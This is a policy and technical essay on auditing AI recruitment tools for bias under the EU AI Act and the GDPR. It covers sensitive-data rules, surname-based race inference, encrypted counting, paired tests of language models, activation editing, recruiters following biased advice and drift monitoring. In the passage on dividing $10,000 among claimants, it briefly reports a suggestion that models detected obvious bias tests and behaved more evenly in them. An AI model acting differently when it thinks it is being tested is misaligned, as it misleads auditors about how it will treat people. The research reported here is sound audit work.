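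The "strictly necessary" test probably also limits which traits a vendor collects and from how many people. A vendor checking for ethnic bias doesn't need to know anyone's religion, and if 3,000 applicants are enough to reveal a gap, it would struggle to justify collecting data on 300,000. Reusing the data is riskier. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) concludes that a company would breach both the AI Act and the GDPR if it collected sensitive data to correct bias in recruitment and then used them for something else.

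Article 4a(2) extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. They must meet the same six conditions, and the bias they are looking for must also be likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. An employer can therefore test its own cut-off and its recruiters' choices, which the vendor never sees. A car insurer can test its pricing model even though the Act doesn't class it as high-risk.

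But paragraph 2 "does not create any obligation" to look for bias. Article 10 will require vendors of high-risk systems to examine their data, while an employer worried about lawsuits can choose never to test for ethnic bias.

The permission already applies, although the high-risk duties don't start until December 2027. The European Union explains in the recitals to the Omnibus that providers should be able to look for bias lawfully while they prepare for those duties. A vendor therefore can't credibly say that it is still waiting for legal permission to test.

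Sex and age are not special category data, so none of the six conditions applies to them. An employer that compares men with women, or applicants over and under 50, only has to follow the GDPR's ordinary rules. Privacy law therefore does little to justify an audit that leaves out both. Nationality isn't special category data either, and Amsterdam used it to test its welfare model, but a comparison by nationality puts Dutch citizens of Moroccan descent in the same group as all other Dutch citizens.

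### How wide the exception should be

People who want auditors to have these data argue that bias otherwise stays hidden. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* says that a provider can hardly detect indirect discrimination without knowing who belongs to which group. Leaving a trait out of the data does not prevent bias, and *Some HCI Priorities for GDPR-Compliant Machine Learning* (2018) notes that an organisation that does so is unlikely to have the true values it needs to check for bias. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026), which is mainly about insurers, says that fairness rules often restrict the data needed to test for fairness.

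Data protection authorities fear that companies will abuse a broad exception. Almost any AI system might be biased, so a general permission to look for bias could become a general permission to collect sensitive data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's institutions, gave a joint opinion on the Omnibus in January 2026. They supported the wider permission in principle, according to Matheson's *EDPB-EDPS publishes opinion on AI Digital Omnibus proposal*. But they objected that the Commission had lowered the threshold, and in their press release (EDPB and EDPS, 2026) they wanted to confine the permission to cases where the risk from bias is "sufficiently serious".

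The final text moved towards them on most points, as a comparison with the Commission's November 2025 proposal shows.

| What the authorities wanted | Commission's proposal | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| A test of strict necessity | "Necessary" for providers of high-risk systems, "necessary and proportionate" for everyone else | "Strictly necessary" for everyone |
| A limit to sufficiently serious risks | No separate test | Under paragraph 2, the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination |
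| Examples of systems outside the high-risk list that justify using such data | None | One, in the recitals: tools that assess applications for public permits or licences |
| Confirmation that data protection authorities supervise this processing | Not in Article 4a | Not in Article 4a, though the GDPR, which they enforce, still applies |

DLA Piper's *Navigating Simplification Without Sacrificing Safeguards* (2026) reports that the authorities accepted that bias in lower-risk systems can do harm but worried about weakening a core GDPR safeguard. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, criticised the Omnibus as a whole, accusing the Commission of presenting far-reaching changes as technical ones and so avoiding an impact assessment.

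The authorities accept that auditors sometimes need these data, and LinkedIn's researchers accept that holding them is dangerous, so the two sides disagree less than their argument suggests. For hiring, the final wording seems about right. A vendor can easily explain why it matters to test a screening tool for ethnic bias, so the strict necessity requirement should not stop a serious audit. The lack of any duty on employers will probably keep more bias hidden than the six conditions will.

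### Asking people, or guessing

Asking people is the most accurate method for those who answer, but many don't. About 6% of LinkedIn's US members have told the company their race in a voluntary survey, and they may differ from those who haven't. Osoba and colleagues tried to correct for any such difference statistically, and got the direction of bias right but could not reliably estimate its size. Employers can probably get more answers by asking during the application, since about 40% of applicants in the pymetrics data had stated their race.

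LinkedIn therefore also estimates race from surnames and locations, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It combines US census figures on how common each surname is in each racial group with figures on the racial makeup of each area. Suppose half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white, and a Black American is three times as likely as a white American to live in her neighbourhood. The method then gives a 75% probability that she is Black.

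*Some HCI Priorities for GDPR-Compliant Machine Learning* explains that guessing a person's ethnicity does not avoid the European ban, because inferred special category data still count as special category data. Many European censuses also don't record ethnicity, so the tables needed to infer it from surnames may not exist, and surnames can't be used to infer disability.

### How wrong guesses shrink a gap

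Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and the tool selects 50% of group A and 35% of group B. The auditor guesses group membership from names and gets 20% of each group wrong. The 1,000 people she labels as group B are 800 actual members, of whom the tool selected 280, and 200 members of group A, of whom it selected 100.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
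|---|---|---|---|
| True groups | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 350 of 1,000 (35%) | 0.70 |
| Groups as the auditor labels them | 470 of 1,000 (47%) | 380 of 1,000 (38%) | 0.81 |

The gap shrinks from 15 percentage points to 9, and a tool that fails the four-fifths rule now passes it. When the groups are the same size and the auditor mislabels the same share, e, of each, the effect is:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − 2e)

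More applicants would not help, because every additional batch contains the same share of wrong labels.

LinkedIn counts each person towards every racial group in proportion to the probability that they belong to it, rather than assigning them a single race. The woman in the earlier example would count as 0.75 of a Black member. This is better for privacy but does not remove the error. If the auditor in the hiring example counted everyone she labelled B as 80% B and 20% A, and the reverse for those labelled A, the measured gap would fall further, to 5.4 points. Weighting gives the right answer only if people with the same surname and neighbourhood fare equally well whatever their race. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that estimates made this way can be biased.

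Wrong labels can also exaggerate a gap. Suppose a tool selects 50% of group A and 350 of the 1,000 people in group B, a gap of 15 points. The auditor labels all of group A correctly but mistakes 200 members of group B for group A because their names are common in group A. If the tool selected half of those 200, it selected 250 of the other 800, and the measured gap is almost 19 points. The direction of the error depends on whether the people with misleading names fare better or worse than the rest of their group.

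An auditor who knows the error rates can correct for them. In the first example, she would divide the 9-point gap by 0.6 to recover the true gap of 15 points. But to learn those rates she needs a sample of people who have stated their group, so she still needs some sensitive data. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* urges more caution with guessed race than regulators and companies usually show, and mentions the alternative of publishing the range of gaps consistent with the errors.

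### Invented applicants and trusted third parties

Synthetic data avoid the privacy problem because the applicants are invented. A vendor can assign them ethnicities and see how the tool scores them. Like any paired test, this can't establish how many real applicants from each group have the career breaks or postcodes that the tool penalises. If the vendor guesses how common these are in each group, the guess largely determines the measured gap between groups. Copying the patterns from real people requires someone to have collected their sensitive data.

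A trusted third party could hold the data instead. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* cites UK government work from 2023 on such intermediaries, which would test an insurer's decisions for bias without telling the insurer anyone's race. For a hiring tool, the employer would send the intermediary its applicants' results and get back each group's selection rate. The data would be as accurate as people's own answers, but one organisation would hold sensitive details about applicants to many employers, so a single leak could do a lot of harm. In the EU, the intermediary would need its own legal basis, such as a national law, because Article 4a covers only providers and deployers.

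### Counting without seeing the data

Encryption lets an organisation calculate a gap between groups without putting names, race and results together in one readable file. LinkedIn does this by splitting the work between two of its own teams. The testing team holds the race estimates, and the product team holds the results of the system under test.

Both teams encrypt the members' identity numbers with their own keys, using a method that gives the same result whichever key is applied first. They can then match their records without seeing whose records they are. The product team also encrypts its results, in a form that lets the testing team multiply them by the race estimates and add up the products without reading them. The product team decrypts only the totals, and the system deletes everything about individual members.

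Repeated tests could still expose someone, so LinkedIn deliberately falsifies some of the survey answers first. With six racial categories, the chance that an answer stays true is:

chance of keeping the true answer = e^ε ÷ (e^ε + 5)

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and ε sets the level of privacy, with lower values giving more privacy. At an ε of about 3, each answer has an 80% chance of staying the same and a 4% chance of changing to each of the other five, so no record proves anyone's race. These false answers shrink a measured gap, as wrong guesses do, but the auditor knows their exact rate and can correct for it.

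LinkedIn has used the system on two of its ranking products, so the approach works at scale. But encryption does not make the race estimates more accurate. LinkedIn also needs rules about who may run which tests, including minimum group sizes, because comparing two runs that differ by one person could reveal that person's data. Since both teams work for LinkedIn, outsiders have to trust the company's account of the result. Airbnb and Meta built similar systems but brought in outside organisations to help with the calculation.

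### What the ban on access means for outside auditors

Article 4a(1)(d) could make such help difficult in Europe, because it bars other parties from receiving or accessing the special category data. Read literally, it prevents an employer from showing applicants' ethnicity to an independent auditor. The employer could argue that a hired auditor is not another party, since the GDPR does not treat a firm that handles data only on a client's instructions as a "third party". However, Article 4a is worded differently, and an auditor who acts only on the client's instructions has little independence. University researchers and journalists could not use this argument.

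It is safer for the employer to run the auditor's tests and give her only the totals, as Amsterdam did with journalists. The AI Act's recitals, quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), favour technology that brings algorithms to the data without anyone transmitting or copying the raw records. To rely less on the employer's word, the auditor could watch the tests run, or add invented applicants and check that the totals change as they should.

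The same condition affects employers and vendors. An employer with 12 disabled applicants can't measure a gap reliably, and it can't send their health data to the vendor to combine with other employers' data. It could instead send counts, such as five recommended out of 12, and the vendor could add the counts from all its clients for similar jobs. Very small counts may still identify people, so the vendor would need a minimum group size or an encrypted sum. It is unclear whether sending encrypted health data counts as transmitting them under Article 4a, and it would help if the Commission settled this in its guidelines.

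Deleting the data also makes later checks harder. If a vendor corrects its tool in March and deletes the ethnicity data, an authority can't rerun the test in June. The vendor should therefore keep the counts for each group, the test code and both versions of the model. If the authority doubts the counts, it will need a new test on new applicants.

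## Whether tests of a model predict how people will be treated

An auditor who knows every applicant's race and sex still has to decide what to test. Some people think testing the model before anyone uses it is enough. Others think an auditor can judge only the decisions an employer makes with its own job adverts, cut-off and recruiters.

Testing can catch bias before a model rejects anyone. It is also cheap, and one test may serve many employers. TypeSafe, for example, sells a model for quick structured decisions and runs the same model for every customer, according to *When the Top Answer Decides* (Havinga, 2026). *BiasLab* (2026) argues that HR departments should evaluate a language model before relying on its advice.

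The argument against relying only on tests of the model is that no applicant deals with the model alone. The employer's software puts her CV into a prompt, perhaps next to other people's, and a recruiter acts on the output. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, conclude that passing a test in one format does not certify a model for the other formats a company might use. WIDE+'s *Refining regulation policy and governance for more effective mitigation of intersectional discrimination* (2025) reports that researchers on the hiring project FINDHR want stress tests before launch and continuous monitoring afterwards.

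### Which groups language models favour

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports paired tests of 14 language models. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for about 6,000 real US job postings. The candidates in a pair had the same education and work history, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black one. The model answered "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should get a phone interview.

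Only the pairs that get different answers reveal a gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, accepted only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443:

gap = (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

That is slightly more than the 1.6 points in the economists' experiment with 83,000 fictitious applications. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, although two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. Results for sex followed a similar pattern.

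| Model | Race gap (percentage points) | Gender gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 in favour of white names | 1.92 in favour of men |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 in favour of Black names | 2.12 in favour of women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67 in favour of Black names | 0.18 in favour of women |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.37 in favour of Black names | No significant gap |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No significant gap | No significant gap |

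The evidence for a change of direction depends on a single 2023 model, although *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists two earlier audits of GPT-3.5 that also found bias against women or minorities. Gao and colleagues suspect that the training meant to make models behave well first overcorrected and later moved towards neutrality, but they did not test this. A vendor that replaced GPT-3.5-turbo with GPT-4o-mini, which favoured Black names by 0.61 points, could have reversed its tool's bias without changing anything else.

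Testing race and sex separately can miss bias that depends on both. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an audit with over 360,000 randomised résumés in which leading models gave Black men lower scores and Black women higher ones.

Havinga tested six "decision models", which return a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. The questions included whether to grant someone a loan or a visa. Five of the six models gave women a significantly better chance than men, by at most 1.5 percentage points on average. Changing the person in the question from a man to a woman altered between 34 and 110 of 3,150 decisions, depending on the model.

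### When the form of the answer changes the result

Lukk suggests that audits disagree partly because auditors ask models for different kinds of answer. He gave 14 models 600 invented appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education. When the models rated appeals one at a time from 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white claimants. When the models ranked appeals side by side, Asian claimants ranked 0.067 places below white claimants, and Black and white claimants ranked about equally. An auditor could therefore report bias for or against minorities, depending on which task they chose.

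Lukk also asked the models to divide $10,000 among several claimants. When the appeals differed only in the names, the typical model split the money equally every time. When he also varied the stories, so that the comparison looked less like a test of bias, the average gap between white and other claimants rose from $36 to $121. This may be because the models detected the obvious tests and split the money more evenly in them.

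Vohra and Ravikiran checked whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and found no reversal. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant gap after correction. For hiring, they could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one Lukk found, but their test was not sensitive enough to do so for lending or triage.

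They also found a more innocent explanation for equal splits. The models tied otherwise identical applications every time, even when the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so a tie does not show that a model has a hidden racial preference. The order of the list did affect the ranking. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 places, which is at least comparable to any race effect in the study. The direction of order effects varies. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), four models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. An employer should shuffle the order for each comparison, and an auditor should check that this happens.

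Forcing a model to choose between candidates can produce a much larger gap between groups than allowing ties or asking for scores. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested nine models on 620 invented Australian résumés with different cultural clues. When the models had to pick one of two résumés, the ratio of the groups' selection rates was 0.39, far below the four-fifths (0.8) threshold. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models chose a tie in at least 94% of comparisons, and the gap disappeared. When the models scored résumés out of 100, scores differed between groups by less than 0.13 points.

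Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 spurious and attribute it to the test's format and the order of the résumés. That is fair if the question is whether the models prefer one culture to another. But *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) points out that many real screening systems have to choose between candidates. If an employer's product works that way, a rejected applicant loses the interview whether the cause is prejudice or formatting, so the auditor should test the forced choice too. The paper also proposes testing whether a tool picks the better candidate and declares a tie when the two are equal. If the tool can't declare a tie, it should pick each group about half the time when candidates are equal.

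A cut-off can also turn a slight preference into a lopsided set of decisions. Havinga asked one model, clef-flash, whether a girl or a boy had written phrases that gave no clue to the writer's sex. It gave "girl" an average probability of 59%, but when it picked one answer, it picked "girl" 89% of the time. Software that uses only the top answer would get the 89% figure. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés. Several had only small gaps between groups but still gave some résumés lower scores for details irrelevant to the job. Such small shifts can similarly decide who gets the top score and makes the shortlist.

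### Names and other clues to a person's group

Audits also differ in how they signal a person's group. Most use names, which may barely affect some models' output. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that this could partly explain their null result, which came from a test using 40 names. An audit that signals race through dialect or membership of a student society may get a different result from the same model.

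Removing names from résumés does not remove other clues to a candidate's background. Chen and Xiao's résumés had no names and listed only English as a language, but the models still identified the intended background 76% of the time from descriptions of activities and interests. They were always right when the clues were obvious, but accuracy ranged from 9% to 69% across models when the clues were faintest. The guesses had no detectable effect on the scores in this experiment, so recognising someone's background does not necessarily lead to bias.

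Auditors can also create a gap by accident. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's own checks, rewording the prompt seemed to produce a gap of about 0.3 points against Black candidates on the five-point scale. But the Black names in that sample were attached to weaker applications, and the gap disappeared once both groups had the same applications. They also planted known gaps in some rankings to see whether their method would find them. An auditor who reports no bias should do the same, because that result is weak evidence if the test cannot find a planted gap.

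### Adding the employer's own details

Many audits use short prompts, whereas a real employer might describe its company and tell the model to be selective. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks tested how much this matters in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They took 111 real CVs from IT workers, changed the names to signal race and sex, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles. With short prompts, the gaps in interview rates by race and sex were close to zero.

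Karvonen and Marks then kept the same CVs and instructions against bias, but added the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small 24B's gap between Black and white candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Wherever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

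The effect was hard to predict. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's remarks about diversity were responsible, but deleting them left the gap about the same size. Gaps also appeared when the only clue to race was a college affiliation, with models favouring people connected with Howard or Morehouse, both historically Black institutions, over people connected with Georgetown or Emory.

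Since instructions did not work reliably, Karvonen and Marks edited the models' internal numbers, or activations. They used a separate set of invented decisions to find the directions that represent race and gender inside each model. They then moved every CV to the midpoint between the two groups:

new activation = old activation − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction

For example, if texts about white people average 2 along the race direction and texts about Black people average 6, the edit puts every CV at 4. The model can then no longer tell the groups apart along that direction. The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test and usually to below 1, including when college was the only clue to race. It also lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

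The experiment has limits. Karvonen and Marks could edit only the four models whose weights are public, and the prompts generally lacked a detailed job description. They compared only Black candidates with white candidates and men with women. Models released since then may react differently.

Later work supports the finding about instructions. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models with Japanese prompts and Japanese-style CVs. The models favoured women, and telling them to be fair did not solve the problem. Vohra and Ravikiran's null result does not contradict this, because they used minimal prompts without company details.

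The evidence for editing is weaker. Karvonen and Marks cite an attempt by Nguyen and Tan that roughly halved racial bias in two small models but worked poorly when the prompt changed. In the study of book and film recommendations described earlier, removing a gender direction widened the gap.

The software around a model can also reduce bias. *First, Do No Harm (with LLMs)* (Xing and Gouliev, 2025) reports a medical test that connected DeepSeek V3 to web search and a database of cases. With these additions, the average difference between racial groups in how the model ranked key diagnoses fell by about a third. The test used only ten cases, but it is another reason to audit the whole product.

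### Whether recruiters correct a biased recommendation

Employers often count on recruiters to catch bad AI recommendations. Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested this in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) with 528 people, who completed 1,526 rounds of résumé screening for 16 occupations. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. The researchers matched the candidates' qualifications and signalled race through names and membership of student or cultural groups. They simulated the AI's recommendations to control their bias.

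Participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often when they had no AI recommendations or neutral ones. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants also favoured that group, up to 90% of the time. This happened whether or not the AI's bias matched common stereotypes. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor sometimes followed them.

The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that participants who first took an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations, were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the racial stereotype for the job. This effect is far too small to offset an AI that people follow 90% of the time. The article suggests that companies could include such tests in hiring training, but also quotes researcher Aylin Caliskan, who does not want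 to put all the responsibility on the people using AI.

For a larger experiment at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers or taken part in a lending game, and the professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

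About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored sex and nationality, and the rest received them from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told both AI groups which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, people were no less likely to follow the discriminatory AI than others were to follow the fair one. Professionals deciding without AI somewhat favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI, and professionals using the discriminatory AI favoured men. The fair AI did not remove bias by nationality, partly because people overruled it in favour of the applicants they preferred, who tended to be of their own nationality for both Italians and Germans.

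These professionals followed the AI much less closely than Wilson and colleagues' participants did. Even when the AI clearly graded one applicant higher, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. This is probably because Wilson and colleagues' candidates were equally qualified, so a recommendation could easily influence the choice, whereas the professionals saw real differences between applicants and had money at stake. Neither experiment reproduces a recruiter's normal work, but in both, a biased AI changed whom people chose. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's policy research group, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination.

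This matters for Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that oversight must protect fundamental rights as well as accuracy, so an employer's reviewer has to consider discrimination law and is not bound by the vendor's statistical definition of fairness. This is hard for a recruiter who sees one application at a time and cannot see a pattern across hundreds. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, Gaudeul and colleagues found that people put their company's interests above their own idea of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI.

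*AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, a Parliament Magazine article by researchers, argues that the law should require evidence that human oversight works. It accepts that oversight sometimes does, citing child welfare experts in the UK who have corrected wrong algorithmic advice. But in the researchers' own experiment, people did not learn to ignore poor recommendations, even with an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice.

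An employer could run such a test by mixing invented applications into the recruiter's queue. Some would describe strong candidates whom the tool has wrongly marked "do not recommend", half with men's names and half with women's. If the recruiter overrides the tool for eight of ten men but only three of ten women, the human review is adding bias. If she never overrides it, the review offers no protection against the tool's mistakes.

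### What an audit in use has to record

To audit decisions made with a tool, an employer needs to log what the tool recommended and what the recruiter then did, and compare each across groups. Suppose 400 men and 400 women apply over three months.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended by the tool | 200 (50%) | 200 (50%) |
| Recommended, but rejected by the recruiter | 20 | 50 |
| Not recommended, but interviewed anyway | 30 | 10 |
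| Interviewed | 210 (52.5%) | 160 (40%) |

An audit of the tool alone would give an impact ratio of 1, but the ratio for interviews is 0.76, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. The whole gap comes from the recruiter, who overruled the tool against women more often than against men, and in their favour less often. She may have had good reasons, so the log should also record why she overruled each recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues likewise recommend reviewing overrides for bias and monitoring outcomes.

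The log should record the model version, the prompt, the job advert, the score, the cut-off and the candidate's place in any list. Without these, an auditor who finds a gap can't reproduce the decisions.

*Designing for Ethical AI* (Narayanan, 2025) used HR data to test eight tools that automate much of the work of building a model. Four were designed for people who don't program, and four were code libraries. Few had built-in ways to monitor bias after launch, and users often couldn't trace what had been done to make a model fairer. Bias monitoring and a record of fairness changes are both worth checking for before an employer buys a tool.

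### Updates and drift

A model can change without the employer doing anything. Lukk notes that AI companies regularly update a model without changing its name, and that only some offer a fixed, dated version. The employer or its vendor should therefore keep a set of paired CVs and run them through the model again after every update, with the real prompt, job adverts and answer format.

The test set has to be large. If about 6% of pairs get different answers, as with GPT-3.5-turbo, a tester needs about 1,000 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 2 percentage points, and about 18,000 for a gap of half a point. Some models also give different answers when asked the same question again. When Havinga sent TypeSafe's model 9,450 identical requests a second time, 135 of its top answers changed. A tester should measure this variation first to avoid mistaking it for the effect of an update.

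Treatment can also change while the model stays the same. A new advert may attract different applicants, or a new manager may raise the cut-off. This gradual change is called drift, and the employer can detect it by tracking each group's selection rate. Monthly figures are often too erratic for this. If 100 men and 100 women apply each month and each has a 50% chance of selection, the women's selection rate will fall below 80% of the men's by chance in about one month in 17. Combining three months of figures reduces that to about one three-month period in 300.

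Running both checks helps the auditor find the cause. If the live ratio falls and the results on the fixed test set change too, the auditor should check the model first. If the test results stay the same, the auditor should look at the applicants, the adverts, the cut-off and the recruiters.

There is no agreed figure at which an employer must act. *MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI assessment has many metrics but few settled thresholds, and that findings often do not transfer from one use to another. It expects much to depend on expert judgement under the AI Act. An employer should at least decide in advance what would make it investigate or switch the tool off, because it will be tempted to explain away a bad figure after seeing one.

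### When the employer rents the model

Many hiring products run on a general language model that the vendor rents from another company. In these cases, no single organisation has all the information an auditor needs.

| | What it controls | What it is best placed to test |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the general model | The model's internals and updates | Bias across many tasks, and the effect of editing activations |
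| Vendor of the hiring tool | The prompt, answer format and order of candidates | Paired tests in the finished product, repeated after each update |
| Employer | The adverts, cut-off and recruiters | Selection rates and overrides by group |

The maker's tests can't replace the others. Havinga found no measurements of bias in the documents published with the decision models he checked, and two makers warned against using their models for important decisions. Even a maker that tests thoroughly can't know that an employer will paste in a page about its culture and ask for the top 10%.

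The vendor can do most of the testing before launch and after updates. As the provider, it will also have to monitor the product under Article 72, and it needs the employer's results to do so. An employer that builds its own screening tool on a rented general model has to do the vendor's part itself.

The contract should give the employer notice of every model change, the right to keep the old version while testing the new one, and a copy of the logs. If the model's maker will not guarantee a fixed version, the vendor can use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The vendor can keep that model unchanged indefinitely and let an auditor examine or edit its activations.
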